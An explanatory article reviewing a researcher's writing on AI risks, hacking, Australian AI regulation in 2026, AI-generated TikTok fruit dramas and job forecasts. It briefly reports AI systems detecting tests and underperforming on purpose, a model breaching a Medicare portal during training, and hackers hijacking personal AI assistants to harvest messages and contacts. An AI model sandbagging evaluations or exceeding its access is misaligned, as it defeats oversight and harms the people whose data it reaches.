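Mirjalili also answered "yes", but for different reasons. He worries more that people will use AI to destroy civilisation than that AI will take over by itself, and he considers militarisation and pervasive surveillance the most obvious way this could happen. AI in weapons would reduce human control and feed an arms race, which could end in a world war. He would sort systems by risk, limit their use in defence and make human oversight mandatory in high-risk settings. His argument doesn't depend on whether machines understand anything, since a fast and unreliable targeting system could help start a war without being clever. He also doesn't explain why recovery from such a war would be impossible.

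In her careers article for the Lowy Institute, Shafiabady writes that advanced weapons still rely on human action and judgement. That claim was already too general, given the automatic targeting on Ukrainian drones. In demanding mandatory oversight, Mirjalili assumes that human control will shrink unless rules preserve it.

### Her 2024 warning about hacking

Misuse is the part of her case with the most evidence from 2026. She had written about one form of it in July 2024 in *Get ready for AI-supercharged hacking*, an article in The Strategist that some listings call "Prepare for AI-supercharged hacking". She describes two dangers there.

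One is better spear-phishing, fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. A crude version might ask you to rate the tiramisu you bought yesterday, and you would trust it because only the bakery should know you bought it. With generative AI, a hacker who has stolen someone's data could write a long email in a friend's style about things that only the friend should know.

The other danger comes from AI assistants on phones and computers. To give personal advice, an assistant needs access to messages, contacts and perhaps photos. A hacker who gains control of the assistant can collect all of this without breaking into each app. In her example, you and two friends are emailing about a birthday present for your brother when a message arrives, apparently from one of them, with links to the kind of gift you discussed. The links could give the hacker a way into your employer's network.

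She cites an estimate that cybercrime cost Australia A$3.5 billion in 2019, including A$1.9 billion in direct losses to victims. She writes that the only answer so far is for individuals and employers to be more vigilant and for governments to publicise the problem. Her description of the assistant suggests that limiting what it can access is another answer.

In both of her scenarios, a person does the hacking and AI makes the deception more convincing. By the following year, AI agents were doing much of the hacking themselves. CSO's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) gives the example of the company XBOW, which topped the US ranking of a site for reporting security flaws after submitting more than 1,000 of them in a few months. In a US government contest, seven teams' systems found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing time. Digital Watch's *Australia warns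 of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, has since warned that frontier AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from days to hours.

Watching for suspicious emails does little against this kind of attack, because no employee receives one when a model breaks in through a flaw in a website. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, Britain and New Zealand urged leaders to patch faster and prepare for inevitable breaches, according to the expert quoted in RMIT University's *What Australia can learn from global conflict to safeguard against cyber threats* (2026). The Signals Directorate also advised organisations to isolate or replace old systems and to use AI for defence. Shafiabady's warnings about phishing and assistants with too much access still apply, but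 her remedy covers only part of the problem. By 2025 she was asking for rules on the companies that make the models.

### Three demands and the law in late 2026

Shafiabady asks for enforceable "red lines" for AI, rigorous testing before deployment, and independent evaluation as capabilities grow. She doesn't propose a specific red line or say who should enforce the lines.

A red line is a use or capability that rules forbid outright. To enforce one, a government needs a definition precise enough to test, a way to detect violations, and the power to stop or punish a company. Suppose a rule forbade any model from helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. Evaluators would have to decide who counts as untrained and how much help is too much, given what people can already find in a library. The rule would also have to bind foreign developers, because people can use models made in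 other countries.

The European Union has such rules for some uses. Its AI Act has banned practices such as social scoring since February 2025, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. No worldwide treaty sets similar limits, and the Bletchley Declaration is not binding.

Testing before release requires agreed measures of dangerous abilities and a result that would block the release. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and they can't be recalled afterwards. But a passing result may be misleading. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall mentions experiments in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and underperformed. A test just before release would also have come too late for the model that entered the Medicare portal, which was still in training at the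 time. Shafiabady's demand would need to cover training and use inside the company as well.

To evaluate a model independently, outsiders need access to it, enough expertise and computing power to examine it, and funding that does not depend on the developer's goodwill. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says Australia's AI Safety Institute works with the leading laboratories under memorandums of understanding and takes part in joint international tests. The institute's budget is A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7.4 million a year. Weatherall compares this with roughly A$11 million a year in Singapore and A$460 million allocated in Britain's 2025 spending review. OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025.

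Funding alone does not give an evaluator the right to examine a model. In November 2026, the British parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers for model access among the gaps in UK rules. Other gaps it listed include independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, controls on training and internal use, and the power to stop a developer. All three of Shafiabady's demands would therefore require new law even in the UK, which has a large testing institute.

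Australian policy changed direction twice in the two years around her article. The government proposed mandatory guardrails in 2024 (Kosterit, 2026). In December 2025, two months after the panel, its National AI Plan ruled out a separate AI law and relied on existing ones, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology*. By July 2026 the government had reversed this and was planning mandatory national standards, with legislation expected early in 2027, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The Medicare breach cannot have caused the reversal, because ministers learned of it afterwards, but it added pressure for stricter rules on AI companies.

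In October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the committee the company would support mandatory incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

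On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and six duties for companies that develop the most advanced models. EconoTimes lists them:

- maintain security controls during development and deployment
- manage serious risks from their models
- permit independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes

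Independent evaluation comes closest to what Shafiabady asked for. The announced duties do not mention testing before release, though the duty to manage serious risks may come to include it. None of the six duties is a red line. The regulator could impose "significant" penalties, which would make the duties enforceable, but the government has not given the amounts or a date for the bill.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. These include considering mandatory reports of misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what a model's developers intended) and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Later in November the parliamentary committee made more than 40 recommendations in its final report, including a permanent committee to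 monitor AI. Dynamic Business notes in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* that none of them is law yet.

Shafiabady noted in her careers article that strict regulation slows automation in fields such as medicine and aviation. Her three demands would slow AI companies in a similar way. In Australia, these companies can still release a model without a licence or an outside inspection.

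## The 2026 article on AI-generated TikTok dramas, and her comments in other media

The Conversation published Shafiabady's latest article for general readers, "Unethical brain rot", on 1 April 2026. In it, she and Theresa Dicke ask why millions of people watch "fruit dramas" on TikTok. These short videos, made with generative AI, show cartoon fruits with human features having affairs, voicing racist attitudes and sexually assaulting female characters. Dicke is a professor at ACU's Institute for Positive Psychology and Education, and most of the argument is psychological.

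The trend began with a video of a strawberry cheating on her husband with an eggplant, according to The Express Tribune's *'Cheating fruit' AI trend gains millions of TikTok views*. The best-known series is *Fruit Love Island*, in which the account ai.cinema021 parodies the dating show *Love Island*. Shafiabady and Dicke write that the account has more than 3 million followers and that fruit dramas are getting hundreds of millions of views.

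Other reports give similar figures. According to a post reproduced in the Daily Dot, the account opened on 13 March and averaged 15 million views per video over its first nine days. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, puts the total at 300 million views in nine days. Someone who watches 20 episodes adds 20 views, so the number of viewers could be closer to 15 million than to 300 million.

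### Why people watch

Fruit dramas are a form of AI slop, cheap AI-generated content made in bulk to attract views. Shafiabady and Dicke compare short-video feeds to gambling. People repeat an action more persistently when its rewards are unpredictable, an effect psychologists call variable reinforcement. Viewers keep scrolling because they don't know whether the next clip will be absurd, funny or tragic. A single clip may also move from betrayal to revenge in seconds, and emotional material attracts more attention than neutral material.

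Shafiabady and Dicke also think the fruit characters are strange enough to make people curious but not disturbing enough to drive them away, so viewers keep watching to resolve the tension. They cite research on moral disengagement, which suggests that people judge harm less strictly when it seems abstract or indirect, as when the character being humiliated is a strawberry rather than a real woman.

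The article reports no experiment on people who watch fruit dramas, so these explanations are hypotheses. Variable reinforcement is well established, but it applies just as well to a feed of cooking videos, so it cannot explain why fruit dramas did so well. The argument about tension is weaker because it relies on cognitive dissonance, a theory mainly about conflicts between a person's own beliefs and actions, such as smoking while believing that smoking kills. Wanting to know what happens next is ordinary curiosity, which soap operas have relied on for decades.

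Ludmila Lupinacci, who lectures in digital media at the University of Leeds, offered a more sympathetic explanation in The Standard's *AI generated Fruit Love Island takes TikTok by storm*. She sees a demand for media that help people switch off, laugh or relax for a few minutes, and thinks distressing material on the same platforms may increase that demand. Both explanations could be true, since people can relax with something they also find hard to stop watching.

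### How the feed fills with fruit

The article describes a feedback loop between video makers and the recommendation algorithm, which chooses what each user sees next. The loop depends on videos being cheap to make. A maker describes a scene and an AI tool returns a clip, so nobody has to draw or film anything. Pugnana notes in *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (2026) that one person can generate hundreds of short videos this way.

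The algorithm then predicts how a user would respond to each video and shows the ones that score highest. A simplified score is

score = *a* × predicted watch time + *b* × chance of finishing + *c* × chance of a like, comment or share

where the platform chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. This score does not measure approval. Someone who watches to the end in disgust raises it as much as a fan does, and UMSU reports that many viewers found *Fruit Love Island* uncomfortable but kept watching.

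Views can bring in advertising money. Suppose, with invented figures, that an episode costs $2 to make and earns 20 cents per thousand views. It pays for itself after 10,000 views, whereas an episode that cost $20,000 would need 100 million. Someone could make 100 of the cheap episodes for $200 and recover all of it if one reached a million views. Makers then produce more of whatever did well. This could explain why fruit dramas from different accounts now share much the same melancholy music and betrayal plots, though people copied hits long before AI.

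Shafiabady and Dicke warn that generative systems "can gradually shape our behaviours". In this loop, however, the generator only makes the videos cheap to produce. The recommendation algorithm determines how many people see them, and such algorithms predate AI video.

Platforms have little reason to break the loop. Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, write that this kind of content has become important to platforms. They contrast TikTok with Spotify and YouTube, which police intellectual property more aggressively and spend considerable resources on finding and removing AI-generated content. TikTok's guidelines ban false or misleading content that may cause significant harm, but this doesn't cover obvious fiction such as a talking strawberry.

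Shafiabady and Dicke advise viewers to pause before the next video, skip unwanted ones quickly or select "not interested", and turn off automatic playback and notifications. They make no recommendations for platforms or governments, although six months earlier Shafiabady had called for enforceable rules on AI. A viewer who takes the advice will probably see fewer of these dramas, but their makers will still earn money from other viewers. TikTok could weaken the loop for all its users by giving watch time less weight in its recommendations.

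### Whether the videos do harm

Critics have good evidence that some of these videos are sexist. According to an opinion piece in OA Gamut, two female fruits in the second episode of *Fruit Love Island* fight over a male contestant and shout sexist insults at each other, and the scene treats the fight as comedy. Channel 4's *Inside 'misogynistic' world of AI fruit videos* (2026) reports that critics say the genre recycles sexist tropes. The Daily Perspective's *What's Lurking Beneath the Viral Fruit Videos* (2026) finds that the videos consistently shame female characters, particularly in plots about infidelity and sexual assault. These examples do not show what share of all fruit dramas is sexist.

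The scene that OA Gamut describes makes fun of the women themselves rather than the stereotype of the hysterical woman, so calling the series a parody is not a convincing defence, even though *Love Island* already makes entertainment out of jealous rows. The defence is even less convincing for the plots about sexual assault, because *Love Island* has no such plots to parody.

Shafiabady and Dicke write that the content is "at worst, actively helping to normalise racism and misogyny", but they offer no measurements of whether the videos make viewers more racist or sexist. The research on moral disengagement could even support the opposite conclusion, since viewers who treat the fruits as fictional may not apply what they see to real people.

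In a passage quoted by the writer Doug Belshaw, the commentary *Understanding TikTok* suggests that normalisation might happen as each AI-generated image makes the type it represents slightly more familiar, even to someone who mocks it, and thousands of variants slowly change what feels normal. It concedes in the same passage that "we can barely measure" the technology's effects.

A University of Milan project collects AI "brain rot" through hashtags such as #aislop and sorts it by its characteristics. This can show what circulates, but research on the videos alone cannot show how they affect people. Comparing fans with non-viewers would not show this either, because people who already hold sexist views may be more likely to enjoy the videos. A better test would randomly assign people to watch fruit dramas with or without the sexist plots for several weeks, then compare their attitudes.

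Even a small effect could matter with an audience this large. If one in every 1,000 of 15 million viewers came to take sexual assault less seriously, that would be 15,000 people.

### Removals and extremist versions

*Fruit Love Island* soon began to disappear from TikTok. UMSU reports that only 10 of the 22 original episodes stayed online, after the platform had recommended the series to many users. TikTok did not respond to requests for comment, so the reason for the removals is unclear. It may have considered the episodes harmful, or the reason may have been copyright, since the series imitates a commercial show. Meanwhile, copycat accounts were publishing fake episodes, according to The Standard.

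More violent versions followed. In August 2026, Pugnana and two colleagues at the Italian research group ITSTIME described "fruit gore", in which brightly coloured cartoon vegetables torture and dismember one another. Some clips imitate the methods of drug cartels. In one, a carrot kills a potato with a saw. In another video, a "Carrot Khalifah" adapts an Islamic State slogan, promising that "the Carrot State will rise again". One account that shares such videos refers in its profile to the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division.

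Pugnana shows that such videos exist and argues that their innocent look helps them get past moderators, but gives no count of the videos or their viewers. Pugnana also asserts, without measuring either effect, that the videos make cruelty seem normal and can draw young people towards extremism. According to the article, the makers are imitating a style and are not committed supporters of these movements. The best evidence of danger is in the comments, where users explain which propaganda a clip copies and so help others find the original.

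Pugnana asks more of companies than Shafiabady and Dicke do, saying that TikTok should limit the spread of these videos and that AI providers should monitor their tools for attempts to make them. Moderators would also need to know the original propaganda to recognize it in a video of a carrot giving a speech.

A database run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case as an incident that has already caused harm. An AI system wrote the explanation in the entry, *AI-Generated Violent Fruit and Vegetable Videos on TikTok Linked to Youth Radicalization* (2026), which the OECD says does not represent its official views. The explanation summarises the researchers' warnings but presents a suspected effect as "realized harm", a small example of the fluent but unreliable output that Shafiabady warns about.

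### Which jobs she expects AI to replace

Shafiabady's comments to the press include a forecast about work, which Molloy (2024) reported in *If You Work in These Jobs, It Might Be Time to Consider* on the Australian site news.com.au on 10 October 2024.

| Industry | Jobs she considered at risk |
|---|---|
| Education and health | School and university secretaries, librarians, music teachers, clinic receptionists, dietitians, speech therapists, personal trainers |
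| Professional and business services | Customer service, fast food, sales and public relations staff |
| Leisure and hospitality | Hotel concierges, travel agents, event planners |

She mainly argues that a computer with a camera can show a child how to play an instrument and correct mistakes during practice. She applies the same reasoning to speech therapists and personal trainers. Molloy says that she "modelled" the jobs but doesn't describe the model or give probabilities, and the only rough date ("relatively quickly") is for secretaries. The American radio station 106.3 The Fox repeated part of the list in *Are you worried your job could be replaced by AI?*, which links to a New York Post article of the same date, and all these versions are based on one forecast.

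Later research partly supports her forecast. University of Queensland researchers analysed 3,000 jobs and nearly 14,000 skills and found routine and repetitive roles most at risk, according to UQ SchoolsNet's *UQ study reveals jobs most at risk from AI* (2025). That supports her inclusion of secretaries and receptionists. The study also found that jobs requiring communication, creativity or care are far less likely to be automated, which counts against her inclusion of speech therapists and public relations staff. A speech therapist, for example, has to keep a frustrated child trying as well as correct the child's sounds. Both the study and her forecast concern what AI could do, so neither shows that employers have replaced anyone.

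Victoria University's *These jobs will thrive* cites an estimate that AI could do 32% of Australian jobs, but predicts that much of the impact is years away. It also predicts that more people will work as teachers, hairdressers and carers as the economy grows.

Shafiabady's later writing is more cautious. In her careers article for the Lowy Institute, she calls creativity, ethical reasoning and leadership "distinctly human" and recommends learning to work with AI systems and question their outputs. She calls AI "the new excuse for redundancy" in her November 2025 article in The Interpreter. This criticism is compatible with her forecast, because software may be able to do a receptionist's job even if a company that blames AI for layoffs has other reasons for them.

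An article by another writer in The New Daily (2026) calls such excuses "AI washing" and discusses the software company Atlassian, which cut hundreds of Australian jobs, citing a need to invest more in AI. Cutting staff to pay for AI is different from replacing them with it. Telling the two apart requires checking whether software now does the work of the people who left.

### Misinformation, chatbots and benefits

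Before Australia's election of 3 May 2025, Shafiabady warned readers of The Strategist about AI-powered disinformation and noted that parties could use AI to sharpen their campaigns. Her advice to look for poor lip-syncing can expose a fake video, but it doesn't help with a truthful message that a party tailors to one group of voters. A public record of political advertisements would help more there, because journalists could compare what a party tells different groups.

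In her article on chatbots, Shafiabady writes that the tendency to treat them as thinking beings is not a failure of education or intelligence. Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist, became an example soon afterwards, in May 2026, when he suggested that the chatbot Claude may be conscious, though he did not claim certainty. In *Is Richard Dawkins right about Claude?*, Koplin and Moss (2026) answer no, but they are not surprised that chatbots feel conscious to people. The University of Sydney (2025) describes research that also supports her account of why people are so easily persuaded. The research found that language models write more empathetically and persuasively than most humans and can pass for a person in conversation.

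The chatbot article also conflicts with her answer on existential risk. In Open Forum's *Why deep mind can't think* (2026), a copy of that article, she writes that debates about machine consciousness or "human level intelligence" distract from more immediate concerns, such as who controls AI and who answers for its errors. Four months earlier, she had cited the growing general abilities of AI models as a reason to act against an extinction-level risk. Coghlan had objected to talk of such a risk on much the same grounds she now gives.

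The benefits she describes come mostly from systems built for one task. Stannard mentions her work on bridge and coal mine safety, lung disease detection and beer production, but gives no results for the bridges, mines or beer. Shafiabady told Stannard that she wants to use AI for research and "the social good". Some changes in her jobs forecast would also benefit customers. For example, she expects music lessons from a computer to be easier for parents to arrange and possibly cheaper.
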